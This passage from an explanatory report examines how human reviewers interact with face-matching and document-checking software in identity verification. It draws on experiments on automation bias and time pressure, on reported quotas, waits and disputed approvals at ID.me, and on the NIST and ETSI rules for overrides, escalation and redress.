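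People may lose the ability to discount a system's bad advice when the faces are harder to match. In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025), 320 crowdworkers in five European countries each judged 30 pairs of faces from either a normal or a hard set. Most participants answered first, then saw a system's suggestion and similarity score, and could revise their answer. Suggestions that were right 95 percent of the time raised accuracy from 71 to 80 percent on the normal pairs and from 58 to 65 percent on the hard ones. Suggestions that were wrong 95 percent of the time lowered it from 64 to 61 percent on the normal pairs, but from 54 to 38 percent on the hard ones.

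On the hard pairs, bad advice therefore hurt the crowdworkers' performance more than good advice helped it. They also rated the accurate and inaccurate systems about equally useful on those pairs, but preferred the accurate one on the normal pairs. With 20 people in each group, the changes of two or three points may be chance, but the 16-point fall is harder to dismiss.

No company could sell a face-matching system that was wrong 95 percent of the time, but a system that performs well overall may still fail almost every time against one particular kind of attack. A service most needs its reviewers to disagree with the system in those cases. If the attack also produces faces that are hard to compare, this experiment suggests that reviewers would tend to accept the system's wrong answer.

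The researchers also tested a system that began at 95 percent accuracy, fell to 50 percent and ended at 5 percent. On the normal pairs, its advice lowered participants' scores by about four points when nobody told them about the changes and by about one point when they were told of each one. The groups were again small, so the difference is only suggestive. The finding is relevant to identity services because a supplier can update its software without the reviewers knowing.

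### When impostors are rare

Half the pairs in Carragher and Hancock's experiments showed different people. Real impostors are much less common, and people become worse at spotting them as they become rarer. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed about a quarter of different-person pairs when these made up half the test, but nearly half when they made up a tenth. Ng cites a later study that found the same weakness in people who had checked identity cards professionally for at least a year.

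Reviewers miss impostors partly because they relax their criterion for a match. Someone who has just seen 20 genuine applicants in a row has reason to expect the next one to be genuine too, and will accept a poorer likeness. This keeps total errors down, since most people who look a little unlike their photograph are still the right person, but it makes the reviewer less likely to catch the few who are not.

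Mueller and colleagues tested reviewers with an accurate system and few impostors. They showed Londoners 160 pairs of male faces whose ethnic mix matched the city's, and only 16 pairs showed different people. Participants judged each pair alone and then again with the system's answer. The answers came from a real system, unlike the simulated ones in the other studies, and all of them were right. The researchers told participants that impostors were rare and that the system had been over 99.9 percent accurate in earlier tests. No participant scored 100 percent, although they could have done so by following the system on every pair.

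Since the system made no errors, the experiment cannot show whether people would have caught any. It does measure under-reliance cleanly, because every disagreement with the system was a mistake. The 56 participants who saw only "match" or "mismatch" improved as much in sensitivity as the 54 who saw a similarity score, but they leaned further towards "match" and so missed more impostors. Their confidence also rose by about the same amount on every pair, including those with scores close to the system's threshold. Participants who saw the scores changed their confidence less on those borderline pairs.

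People already leaned towards "match" in the first quarter of the test, even when they judged a pair before seeing the system's answer for it. Mueller and colleagues attribute this partly to the repeated "match" labels, but their follow-up experiment suggests that the rarity of impostors matters more. Another 111 people judged the same pairs with no system at all, and their lean towards "match" did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only labels. People who saw scores leaned less towards "match" than those who had no system. The scores may therefore have reduced a bias that rare impostors produce anyway, and the labels may have added little to it.

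Carragher and Hancock found no reliable benefit from similarity scores, as the small gap between the first two rows of the table above suggests. Their participants could answer only "same" or "different", which would have hidden changes in confidence. They also saw as many impostors as genuine pairs, and a score may be more useful when impostors are rare.

An impostor rate of one in 10 is close to the 9 percent in the example of a fallback queue after face comparison. In a hybrid check, impostors are far rarer than in any of these experiments. They made up about one in 8,900 accepted applicants in the earlier example with forged documents. The experiments did not measure the miss rate when impostors are that rare, but the trend from one in two to one in 10 suggests that it would be high.

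### Whether people see what the software cannot

Supporters of human confirmation can reply that even a reviewer who is less accurate than the software overall can be useful by noticing the occasional mistake that the software cannot detect. Some such mistakes have happened. Fysh and Bindemann mention reports that airport passport gates let men through on women's passports, which any attentive officer should notice.

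Reviewers can catch the system's errors only if people and software find different pairs difficult. Carragher and Hancock found that the difficult pairs partly overlapped. The correlation between the system's similarity score and human accuracy was 0.56 for same-person pairs and −0.27 for different-person pairs, so people tended to struggle with the pairs that were close calls for the system. But the correlations were well short of perfect, and the system scored some pairs close to its threshold that more than 90 percent of people judged correctly.

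Carragher and Hancock's last experiment tested the reply directly. One version of the system was wrong only on easy pairs, each of which at least 89 percent of earlier participants had answered correctly without help. Carragher and Hancock expected people to correct these errors and outperform the system, but the participants scored 82.9 percent against the system's 90.5 percent. They did about as well as participants whose system was wrong on the hardest pairs. Accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the system's answer was wrong. Participants made about 14 mistakes on average, and at most eight of these could have come from accepting the system's errors, so they must also have overturned at least six of its 76 correct answers.

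This seriously weakens the argument that human confirmation makes a good face matcher more accurate. It does less to weaken a narrower proposal, in which a person watches only for glaring errors and otherwise accepts the system's answer, because Carragher and Hancock asked participants for their own decision on every pair. That invited them to overturn close calls as well as obvious mistakes.

Reviewers may also fail to correct errors that the software makes more often for some demographic groups. Mueller and colleagues note that people are worse at matching faces of an ethnicity other than their own, and that some systems perform poorly on ethnic groups missing from their training data. A reviewer could therefore have trouble with the same applicants the software wrongly rejects. Howard and colleagues found that labels shifted volunteers' decision criterion similarly across ages, genders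 and races, but their experiment was not designed to test whether reviewers widen or narrow the software's disparities.

The case for human review is strongest for evidence outside the face comparison. A person might spot the wrong typeface on a card or an unnatural edge around the hair in a video, which a face matcher does not check for. None of the experiments described here included a forged document or a synthetic face, so they do not show that people would fail to spot them.

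There is less evidence on those tasks, and it is not very encouraging. Members of the public did badly with synthetic images and video in the iProov and Veriff tests described earlier. For documents, Fysh and Bindemann cite an experiment in which people accepted more impostors when the photograph appeared inside a passport frame than when it appeared alone, even though nobody had tampered with the passport. The French and German agencies' warning about forged documents on video also applies here.

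Software that checks identity documents leaves reviewers more errors to correct than face-matching software does. An experiment like Carragher and Hancock's, but with genuine and forged cards instead of faces, would show whether reviewers correct those errors.

### How closely the experiments resemble review work

Most participants were members of the public who took part online for a small payment. Carragher and Hancock paid £2.50 for a session averaging 18 minutes, and nobody was harmed if an impostor got through. A trained reviewer who could lose their job might take more care. But many professionals match faces no better than the public, and wrong labels misled Ng's professionals even though they were much better than novices when the labels were right. Facial examiners normally make slow, detailed comparisons, so they are probably more skilled than the staff who process ordinary account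 applications.

Howard and colleagues set no time limit, and Carragher and Hancock kept the faces on the screen until the participant answered, so haste alone cannot explain the errors that participants missed. Reviewers with a quota, by contrast, may have only seconds.

The participants also had less information than many reviewers do. They saw two cropped photographs, with no video, document or fraud signals, and could not ask for a better picture. The experiments are therefore a fair test of face comparison but a poor guide to the whole job. For example, a reviewer who notices that 30 applications came from one device could stop an impostor without judging the face.

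The artificial error rates are harder to interpret. The systems that made mistakes were wrong on 2.4 to 95 percent of pairs, whereas NIST allows one false match in 10,000. Researchers need frequent errors because most participants would otherwise never see one. In a working service, a reviewer might go for months without seeing a false match and come to trust the software more than any participant did. They would then overturn fewer correct acceptances, but they would also be less likely to catch the rare impostor.

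Howard and colleagues point out that most of the software's "no match" results may have an innocent explanation, such as a bad photograph, and that operators could get into the habit of explaining them away. A reviewer might then approve applicants almost automatically, agreeing with the software when it accepts them and overruling it when it rejects them.

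## What quotas and time limits do to reviewers' judgement

A quota limits the average time a reviewer can spend on each case. At 60 cases an hour, the average is one minute, and extra time spent on a doubtful licence leaves less for other applicants. Hurried reviewers may judge the evidence less accurately, and they may also rely more on the software's answer. Psychologists have tested for both effects in face matching, with time limits of a few seconds. The evidence from a working service comes mostly from ID.me, a US company. Its former staff described their targets to reporters, and Congress investigated its waiting times.

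### Two, five or ten seconds per pair

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 US residents 78 difficult pairs of faces, half of which were of two different people. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer "same" or "different" and rate their confidence. They then saw the answer of a simulated face-matching system and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. Each participant judged 26 pairs at each viewing time, and the researchers rotated which pairs appeared at which time.

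The system was right on 72 of the 78 pairs, or 92.3 percent, and the researchers told participants this. They created its errors using Carragher and Hancock's method. At each viewing time, the system wrongly rejected one same-person pair and wrongly accepted one different-person pair.

Average accuracy rose from 65.3 percent before the system's answer to 78.9 percent after it. The breakdown by viewing time is below. The "before" figures are derived from the averages that Hua and colleagues published.

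| Viewing time | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Gain in points | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 | 14.8% |

Participants were about 5 points less accurate with 2 seconds than with 10 when they worked alone, and about 2 points less accurate when they saw the system's answer. The system helped most when people had the least time, and the difference in its benefit between 2 and 10 seconds was statistically significant.

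Participants also changed their answers more often under pressure, which Hua and colleagues interpret as greater reliance on the system. But they point out that some of the increase arose because hurried participants were wrong more often to begin with, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often and had more chances to change their answers.

The weighted-average model introduced earlier can separate the two explanations. Rearranged, it gives *q*, the share of pairs on which people adopt the system's answer:

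*q* = (accuracy after advice − accuracy before) ÷ (system's accuracy − accuracy before)

For 2 seconds, this is (77.6 − 62.8) ÷ (92.3 − 62.8), or 0.50. For 5 and 10 seconds, it is 0.51 and 0.49. By this rough measure, the participants deferred to the system about half the time at all three viewing times. When they had less time, they made more mistakes that the system could correct, but they were about as willing to follow it.

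### Whether hurried people accept more of the system's errors

Hua and colleagues found that wrong advice from the system lowered accuracy at every viewing time, because participants gave up correct first answers. The researchers had predicted that participants would endorse more wrong answers when they had less time, but the drop in accuracy was not significantly larger under time pressure. On pairs where the advice was wrong, accuracy fell by 44.4 percent of its initial level at 2 seconds, 45.3 percent at 5 and 31.1 percent at 10.

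Those percentages differ in the predicted direction, but the experiment was poorly equipped to tell whether the difference was real. With only two errors at each viewing time, a participant could score just 0, 50 or 100 percent on them, and averages of such coarse scores are noisy. The researchers had also planned a sample large enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. They kept errors rare so that the system would resemble the accurate ones now in use. A longer test could include more errors without making the system less accurate.

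The less time participants had, the less accurate they were on the pairs the system got wrong, counting their answers both before and after the advice. Hurried reviewers may therefore let more of the system's errors through because they have seen less, even if its answer sways them no more than other reviewers. Those errors affect a bank in the same way as errors that reviewers let through because the system swayed them.

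Hua and colleagues disclose an earlier experiment with the same aim. Its results followed the predicted pattern but were not statistically significant, despite a large sample. The researchers suspect the faces were too easy, which left the system little to improve, so they chose harder pairs for the second experiment. Their explanation is plausible, but the finding that advice helps hurried people most still comes from only one of two experiments and may apply only to difficult faces.

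Participants' confidence predicted whether they would change an answer better than viewing time did. When they had called their first answer a guess, they switched to the system's answer on 30 percent of the pairs it got right and 33 percent of those it got wrong. When they had answered "definitely", they switched on 6.7 percent of both. They seem to have deferred when they were unsure, largely regardless of whether the system was right. Confidence was broadly similar at all three viewing times although accuracy was not, so people who hurried may not have realised how much worse they were doing.

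Even with 10 seconds, participants finished 12.5 points below the system alone, a shortfall similar to those in the earlier experiments. Going from 2 seconds to 10 had gained them only 2.2 points, which favours the view that software should make the face comparison. However, participants could not look at the faces again after learning that the system disagreed. A reviewer who can reopen the two pictures has a chance to find out which judgement is right.

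### Targets that run across a whole session

Unlike a time limit on each pair, a quota lets a reviewer save time on easy cases and spend it on hard ones. That flexibility does not necessarily help, because a reviewer who falls behind has to hurry through all the remaining cases, including the hard ones. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which one overall time limit did more damage than a strict limit on every trial, and they suggest testing this with automated advice.

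Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, came closer to working conditions by giving participants two extra displays that constantly showed whether they were on track to meet a time target. Participants received no automated advice. The target varied from 10 seconds a pair to 2, and time pressure reduced accuracy, but the target at which the decline began ranged from 8 seconds to 2. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, used photographs from student identity cards, with few impostors. Participants could spend longer on some pairs than others as long as they finished the block on schedule. Performance worsened when the target was 4 seconds.

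In both studies, participants also answered "match" more often as the session went on, separately from the effect of the time target. A reviewer who develops this habit accepts more impostors late in a shift than early in it, even at a constant pace. Mueller and colleagues' results suggested that people are more inclined to answer "match" when impostors are rare, and these studies suggest that repetition adds to that tendency.

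A heavy quota could therefore harm judgement in two ways, by leaving less time for each case and by increasing the number of cases a reviewer sees in a day. Rest breaks may not prevent the second harm. Hua and colleagues cite *Face matching in a long task*, a 2015 study by Alenezi and others. According to its subtitle, enforced rest and desk-switching could not maintain accuracy.

Four seconds is very little time for a reviewer, but Hua and colleagues report that people under no time pressure typically take only 5 or 6 seconds to decide on a pair of faces. In one study they describe, accuracy was about 60 percent when faces appeared for a fifth of a second but close to 90 percent after 2 seconds, as good as with no limit. In another study, both novices and professional facial examiners did worse with 2 seconds than with 30. The time people need evidently depends on the faces.

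Studies of other visual searches suggest that people under time pressure rely more on an automated aid. In a medical task that Hua and colleagues summarise, time pressure made people worse at searching X-rays, and a highly reliable aid offset the loss. But participants with both the aid and the time pressure also searched the images less. In luggage screening, time pressure lowered performance on manual searches but not on aided ones, and people relied on the aid more.

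The reduced searching is a concern for document checks because when the software misses a forgery, the reviewer has to find it without help. Looking at less of the image and working faster appear harmless as long as the aid is right, since the reviewer still gets the correct answer. The face-matching experiments did not test for errors of omission, Skitka's term for overlooking a problem that the aid also missed.

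### ID.me's targets

ID.me verified people's identities for government agencies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its first contract with a state unemployment programme began in Florida in June 2020. In an April letter to two US House committees, ID.me (2022) said it had verified nearly 10 million unemployment claimants over two years. When people could not complete a verification automatically, as happened in 10 to 15 percent of cases, the company sent them to a video call with a trusted referee. It told the committees that only a human could refuse an applicant, never the face-matching software alone.

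That promise made the quality of the human decision very important. Business Insider's *Inside ID.me's torrid pandemic growth spurt* reported that ID.me rushed to hire and train nearly 1,500 workers, most of whom earned $20 an hour or less. Several workers said that colleagues with less than three months on the job had interviewed and trained them.

Former employees told Business Insider that ID.me expected document reviewers to rule on a document every 20 to 30 seconds, video agents to verify about 40 people a day, and email representatives to send around 70 messages a day. Patrick Dorton, a spokesman for ID.me, disputed this account, saying that reviewers averaged 80 seconds per document and that the company encouraged them to ask for help if they could not decide within 60 seconds. The table converts the figures to hourly rates, assuming an eight-hour shift with the two 15-minute breaks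 that Dorton described.

| Work | Reported figure | Cases per hour | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, according to former staff | One every 20–30 seconds | 120–180 | 20–30 seconds |
| Documents, according to the company | 80 seconds on average | 45 | 80 seconds |
| Video calls, according to former staff | About 40 a day | About 5 | About 11 minutes |
| Emails, according to former staff | About 70 a day | About 9 | About 6 minutes |

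The pace in the staff's figures is roughly three to four times the company's average. Over a full shift, it would mean 900 to 1,350 documents, compared with about 340 at the company's average. Participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment judged 78 pairs of faces. A reviewer working at the staff's pace would check that many documents in about half an hour.

Both accounts could be true, since the staff gave a target and the company gave an average. Reviewers may have missed the target, or a few long cases may have raised the average. For example, if three-quarters of documents took 30 seconds and the rest took 230, the average would be 80 seconds. The share of documents that reviewers settled in under 30 seconds would be a much better indicator of the quality of the work, but neither side gave it.

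Video agents had far more time per case than document reviewers, even allowing for applicants who struggled with their cameras. Document reviewers were therefore the most likely to rush a judgement, and they also had the least evidence.

Team leaders showed workers weekly, and sometimes daily, rankings by the number of accounts or documents they had verified. Dorton replied that speed and accuracy counted equally and that the metrics were standard practice for customer service. But customers usually complain about bad service, whereas an impostor whom a reviewer wrongly accepts has every reason not to report the mistake. A ranking by output will therefore look accurate enough unless somebody rechecks the decisions.

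ID.me's contracts also rewarded acceptance. The company told the committees that agencies paid it only when someone verified successfully or logged in, and argued that this aligned its incentives with successful results for the agency. The fee discourages needless refusals, which matters to people waiting for benefits. It does not directly reward stopping impostors, though a company that let too many through could expect to lose its contracts.

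### The disputed approvals

Three email representatives told Business Insider that their bosses had sometimes instructed them to resolve requests on accounts they believed were fake, which could have led to false verifications. One had completed the company's training on forged documents and told managers that some documents were "extremely fake". This person said the managers replied, "That's not our department, approve it anyway", and added that some of those applicants would then have been approved for state unemployment payments.

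Dorton replied that "Email agents do not verify users", which answers a narrower point than the one the staff raised. An email agent with no power to verify anyone might still clear an obstacle holding up a suspicious application. Business Insider's account does not show how often this happened or whether anyone with the proper authority later examined the documents.

If the staff are right, automation bias does not explain these approvals. The representatives had looked at the documents and concluded that they were forged, so they had not deferred to the software. They lacked the authority to act on that conclusion, so more time for each message would not have helped.

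Dorton also said that when the company was unsure whether someone was a fraud, "we bias towards access", so as not to block a legitimate person. In signal detection terms, the company had set a lenient criterion. There is a reasonable case for this when most people in the queue are genuine and a refusal may leave someone unable to pay their rent. But a lenient policy for doubtful cases is different from an instruction to pass a document that a trained employee considers an obvious fake. An output target makes the two harder to distinguish, since a reviewer may be unsure only because they had no time to look.

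Overwork also affected the checks on reviewers. The Verge's *Feds are still using ID.me to scan your face* reported in February 2022 that quality-assurance staff, who were supposed to review the trusted referees' work, had spent 40 to 50 percent of their time on basic document checks since November. Dorton confirmed that they had sometimes helped when waits were long, and called this temporary and useful cross-training. Employees told The Verge that quotas also discouraged supervisors from spending time on junior staff's complaints. If that is right, the company had fewer people looking for mistakes at a time when pressure made mistakes more likely.

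Some cases would not fit any such quota, including some flagged by ID.me's check for duplicate accounts. In a second letter to the committees, in June, ID.me (2022) said that the check flagged about 8 in 10,000 users and that a human reviewer examined every one. A former employee said in ABC15's *'Something about ID.me wasn't right'* that a single flag could involve 200 to 300 accounts, many of them belonging to different people with similar features, such as women of the same race who wore glasses. Looking at each face for 2 seconds would take about 7 to 10 minutes. A reviewer who skipped most of them might treat an innocent applicant as part of a fraud ring.

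### The queue for a human decision

Quotas exist because applicants are waiting. ID.me said that by April 2022, 145,000 people were joining its network every day. If all of them had to prove their identity and 10 to 15 percent needed a video call, the company would have had to handle 14,500 to 21,750 calls a day. At 40 calls per agent, that would take about 360 to 540 agents. This is an upper estimate, because some people join only to claim a shopping discount. But managers still faced a trade-off, because with a fixed number of agents, doubling the length of each call would halve the number of people served.

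The House committees opened their investigation in April 2022 and released their findings that November in *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022). In April 2021, the average wait for a video call was more than four hours in 14 of the 21 states where ID.me verified unemployment claimants. The company had also removed the option to book an appointment because it was "hindering efficiency". Applicants who shared a phone or depended on a library computer therefore had to stay online until an agent was free.

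The underlying records, which the committees published as the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Average Wait Time (in Minutes) for Users Entering ID.me's Supervised Remote Pathway*, show how sharply the waits rose and fell. These are the averages in minutes for five of the states:

| State | January 2021 | April 2021 | July 2021 | January 2022 | March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
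| California | 252 | 281 | 3 | 120 | 29 |
| Florida | 134 | 249 | 2 | 93 | 26 |
| North Dakota | 174 | 575 | 3 | 89 | 24 |
| New Jersey | No figure | 6 | 3 | 95 | 26 |
| Mississippi | No figure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The average wait was measured from when an applicant had uploaded all the necessary documents to when a referee answered, so it would leave out people who gave up before reaching a referee. The former employee who spoke to ABC15 said that many applicants complained of being cut off after hours of waiting, and that some emails had gone unanswered for nearly a year.

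The committees attributed New Jersey's short wait in April 2021 to a contract with another company that let people verify their identity in person. The records only partly support this. Mississippi's average wait was shorter that month, and New Jersey's rose to 95 minutes the following January, when ID.me was also offering the state's claimants in-person appointments. An in-person option still helps people without a computer, but it did not reliably keep the video queue short.

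At a meeting in April 2021, ID.me told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which was considering a contract, that waits were "about 2 hours as of today". The committees concluded that this inaccurately played down the delays. The company's figure was for one day and the committees used averages for the month, so the numbers do not strictly contradict each other. But an official could not have learned from the company's figure that the average wait that month was twice as long in most of the states.

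ID.me told CyberScoop that it regretted the long waits, which it called "short-lived and temporary and caused by historic fraud", and that it had since hired more staff (*ID.me misled IRS on processing times for identity verification, congressional investigators found*). Waits exceeded an hour and a half in several states in November 2020, fell to a few minutes by July 2021, and rose again to well over an hour in most states in January 2022. Staffing was evidently adequate for ordinary months but not for the peaks, when managers have most reason to ask for faster decisions.

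### Attempts to relieve the pressure

In February 2022, ID.me introduced a team of reviewers it called Human in the Loop. When the software rejected an identity card or a selfie, the image went straight to one of them. If the reviewer passed it, the applicant returned to the automated process. If not, the applicant had a video call. The company told PYMNTS that this reduced the share of verifications needing a call by 18 percent (*ID.me Adds Humans to Its Automated Verification Services*).

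The change saved applicants time and reserved the longer interview for harder cases. But the 18 percent measures how many people skipped the call, and some of them could have been impostors. The team's success figure improved with every clearance, whether or not it was correct. Readers could judge the reviewers' accuracy only if the company also published how many of those clearances later turned out to be wrong.

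Two months later, ID.me dismissed 39 employees for inappropriate internal messages, including about half of the 70-person team that reviewed people locked out over suspected fraud, according to Reuters. Dismissed workers said their remaining colleagues had sharply higher caseloads. The company replied that it was moving other staff onto the team and that work had eased after the tax deadline. It told ABC15 that the average wait for a video call was 23 minutes in April and 19 minutes in the first week of May. Those averages do not cover the locked-out users or measure how carefully anyone reviewed their files.

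### What nobody measured

No one in the ID.me case checked whether reviewers' decisions were correct. The former employees described their pace, their instructions and the pressure they felt, and Congress measured delay. The employees chose to talk to reporters, most of them anonymously, so their experience may not be typical, although several people gave similar accounts to different outlets. Hua and colleagues measured accuracy, but in untrained people looking at faces under time limits much shorter than ID.me's fastest target.

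People take 5 or 6 seconds to compare a pair of faces when nobody hurries them, so a reviewer with 20 to 30 seconds would have enough time if that were the whole task. But a document check also involves reading the printed details and looking for signs of alteration on a card the reviewer may never have seen before. It is an open question whether someone can do all of this in 30 seconds or needs 80. Hua and colleagues mention target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control, where officers have the document in their hands.

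ID.me's figures from its first contracts show why approval rates don't measure accuracy. Florida's own software flagged about 52,000 claimants as possible frauds, and the state invited them to verify their identities through ID.me. According to the company, about 26 percent tried, and 86 percent of those succeeded. The people who succeeded may have been genuine claimants whom the state had wrongly flagged, as ID.me suggests, or they may have included some competent impostors. Those who never tried could have been criminals who expected to fail or claimants without a working camera.

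In a fraud case from the same period, federal prosecutors alleged that a New Jersey man had verified fake driving licences through ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. The photographs on the licences showed him in an obvious curly wig. Techdirt's *ID.me Doesn't Have Enough Humans To Backstop Its AI* (2022) argued that people might have stopped the fraud immediately. Perhaps they would have, but a wig does not prove fraud, and the face on each licence was his own. The process lacked a control that could recognise the licences as forgeries or link the accounts to one another. Techdirt's account does not establish whether a reviewer saw any of the licences, so the case cannot show that a quota was to blame. ID.me said that its own investigation had led it to refer the man to the authorities.

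An identity service could test the effect of a quota directly by giving comparable reviewers different targets, adding the same test cases with known answers to their queues, and counting the forgeries they missed and the genuine applicants they refused. If accuracy improved when the target was relaxed, the service could work out how many extra reviewers it would need for a given reduction in fraud. If accuracy did not improve, the service would do better to spend the money on software or better evidence.

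The ID.me evidence comes from one company during an emergency. If its spokesman was right that the targets were standard for customer service, other providers that treat review as customer service may set similar ones. Government customers may not know whether their providers do. In June 2025, Biometric Update's *GAO finds major gaps in IRS biometric ID verification program oversight* reported on a review of the IRS's identity checks by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. ID.me, still a supplier to the IRS, responded that other agencies would also benefit from guidance on metrics and performance benchmarks, and that NIST should take a central role in setting government-wide guidelines.

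## Rules for overriding the system and escalating a case

Some of ID.me's email agents said they had no authority to refuse documents they believed were forged. To avoid this, an identity service has to decide in advance who can overturn the software's result, what evidence they need and what they must record. It also needs rules for escalating cases to a reviewer with more time, evidence or authority. NIST and ETSI (2025) have published detailed rules on most of this, but both largely let the provider decide how sure a reviewer must be before admitting someone the software rejected.

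### From a rejection to redress

If the software does not match a woman's selfie to her driving licence, she can usually try again. ETSI requires the provider to discard pictures spoiled by blur, reflections or bad light and to tell her how to take better ones. No reviewer overrides the software at this stage, because a retry only gives it better pictures.

The provider must also cap the number of attempts, but ETSI does not specify the cap. A low cap gives impostors fewer chances but shuts out people with old phones. If a document check accepted one forgery in 10 and every attempt were independent, an impostor with three attempts would succeed 27 percent of the time. Attempts with the same card are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower.

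If new pictures do not help, a reviewer may examine the file. ETSI requires document reviewers to have a tool for enlarging details and an authoritative reference on what each type of document should look like, such as the EU's public register of identity documents. They must check at least three security features, at least two of which change in appearance as the card moves, as a hologram does. A reviewer therefore cannot clear a card that has only one such feature, even if it looks genuine. To compare faces, reviewers must work through a defined list of features rather than rely on a general impression.

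The provider must keep a tamper-proof record of the evidence and the time the check ended, in a form that lets someone verify the result again. But ETSI only recommends documenting the whole process, and it does not specify whether providers must keep records of failed checks. If an applicant complains about a refusal, the provider may have nothing left to re-examine.

The next step may be a live video interview. NIST requires the agent to make random requests, for example asking the applicant to pass an object between her face and the camera, because a forged video may not show a convincing response. Agents must also learn the signs of manipulated video, such as long delays or patches of skin that differ in tone and sharpness. An agent who suspects fraud needs a way to flag the case for investigation. The interview can produce evidence missing from the file, which gives the agent a better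 basis for an override than a second look at the same two photographs.

The trusted referee has the most discretion. NIST requires providers to document how they handle exceptions and which ones a referee may take. These include a missing document, a service outage and an applicant who cannot take a clear picture. If the applicant's surname differs from the one in an official record, the referee must look at evidence that explains the difference, such as proof of a name change. If no reliable record exists, the referee may compare the details on the applicant's other documents with those on the strongest one. Someone who knows the applicant can also vouch for her, but the provider must first check that person's identity to at least the same standard.

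NIST requires a record of every case a referee handles, including why it went to a referee, who the referee was, what evidence the applicant presented, which checks the referee completed and what they decided. The referee has to give reasons only for a refusal. Those reasons help applicants who want to challenge the decision, but in a fallback queue a referee overrides the software by approving someone it rejected, and an auditor could see that this happened without learning why. The rule also makes approving a doubtful applicant slightly less work than refusing one, which matters to a referee with a quota.

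The last step is redress, a way to complain and have the provider correct a mistake. NIST requires providers to make redress easy for applicants to find and use, and to assess whether it resolves complaints. Redress also covers wrongful acceptances. After a successful check, the provider sends a notice to a validated address or phone number, with instructions for anyone who never applied. A victim of impersonation may discover the fraud this way if the address or number is theirs and not the impostor's.

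A refused applicant needs to know what went wrong, but the same explanation can help a fraudster correct stolen data. NIST therefore requires providers to stop unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details matched official records. ETSI allows a provider to give the specific reason or to say only that the check failed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798* (2026), which covers people who sign up remotely for the EU's digital identity wallets, entitles applicants to more information. When a check fails, the provider must explain enough for the person to help solve the problem and, if necessary, contest the decision.

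These aims conflict less than they appear to. A provider could immediately give reasons such as a blurred picture of the licence, which help a genuine applicant without revealing anything about the stolen data to a fraudster. A reason such as a wrong date of birth would help both, so the provider could discuss it only with someone who has offered more evidence.

### What to tell the next reviewer

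Socure's fallback service, Remote Verifier, gives reviewers a lot of information about why a case has reached them. According to Biometric Update, the company launched it in July 2026 for people who fail its biometric check, do not want automated checks or need a manual route. Its agents can decide a case without a scheduled video call, but ExecutiveBiz reported that the platform also centralises appointment scheduling, so some cases presumably still go to an appointment.

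Socure (2026) said that its software verifies more than 99 percent of identities instantly, and announced the service as a way to "Verify 100% of Identities". The company presumably means every genuine person, but a provider that sells complete coverage has a reason to treat each refusal as a shortcoming. Biometric Update's account gives no figures for how often the agents accept impostors or reject genuine people.

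NIST recommends offering a referee to people who fail the fraud checks in an automated session. A provider that does so must give the referee a summary of the failures. Without it, the referee would approve some people whose documents and faces looked fine but whose applications had failed the fraud checks.

The objection to the summary is that it may anchor the referee, pulling later judgements towards an early verdict. The labels in Howard and colleagues' experiment had this effect, whether they supposedly came from a computer or a person.

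Anchoring can also lead a referee to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the software rejected a selfie because of a shadow across the applicant's nose. The referee reads "no match", looks at the pictures and, partly because of the label, finds the noses different. The file now seems to contain two reasons for doubt, but both come from the same shadow. A report that the phone number has just moved would be separate evidence because it comes from a different source.

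The summary is more useful to the referee if it contains specific facts rather than just a risk rating. A referee who reads "Number moved to a new device yesterday" can ask the applicant about it, and may learn that they just bought a phone. "High risk" gives the referee nothing specific to investigate, which makes it easier to simply agree. NIST requires a summary but does not specify when the referee must read it, so a provider could comply by having the referee judge the face and the document before seeing the fraud results.

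### Who can be trusted with an override

NIST requires providers to train and test reviewers who compare faces, and to retest them every year. The training should use realistic attacks, including relatives, twins and lookalikes. Reviewers who inspect documents need the same kind of training and testing, plus a new test whenever an important new kind of forgery appears. Anyone who does badly gets more training. Referees must also learn to notice distress, confusion or signs of coercion, because a genuine applicant may be acting on a scammer's instructions. The document and face checks could then all be correct, and the provider could still open an account for a criminal.

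Software has to meet fixed error limits, but these rules set no pass mark for people, so each provider can decide what score is adequate. That is a serious gap, given how widely individual passport officers' scores varied. ETSI also requires yearly training, "sufficient time" for reviewers, and working conditions that do not impair their judgement. This seems to rule out the harshest quotas, but the standard gives no figure, so an auditor would have to decide whether 30 seconds is sufficient.

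The rule that a person must confirm a suspected duplicate account is easy to justify. NIST allows at most one false alarm in 1,000 searches. At that rate, searches on 100,000 applicants who have no other account could falsely flag 100 of them. If the searches also found 100 real duplicates, half of the alarms would be false.

An applicant whose selfie fails to match her own licence has no such protection. NIST only recommends that providers offer her a referee. Yet at the permitted error rate, 1 genuine applicant in 100 fails this comparison, 10 times as many as could face a false alarm in the duplicate search. The rules may differ because a duplicate suggests fraud while a mismatch could come from a bad photograph, but either result can keep a genuine applicant from opening an account.

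A dishonest reviewer can also use an override to admit an accomplice. NIST requires controls against collusion by anyone who can intervene in a decision, but leaves the choice of controls to the provider. ETSI recommends assigning documents to reviewers at random. With 50 reviewers on duty, an applicant would then have a 1 in 50 chance of reaching a particular reviewer. Escalation weakens this protection. If two referees handle all the difficult cases, the chance rises to 1 in 2, so referees, who have the most discretion, need controls beyond random assignment. For example, the provider could require a second person to approve a referee's decision to clear an applicant.

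### When European rules require a reviewer

ETSI's requirement that a person examine photographed identity cards dates back at least to the previous version of the standard. Slides by Armata (2022) on that version called for manual review when a provider scans a physical document.

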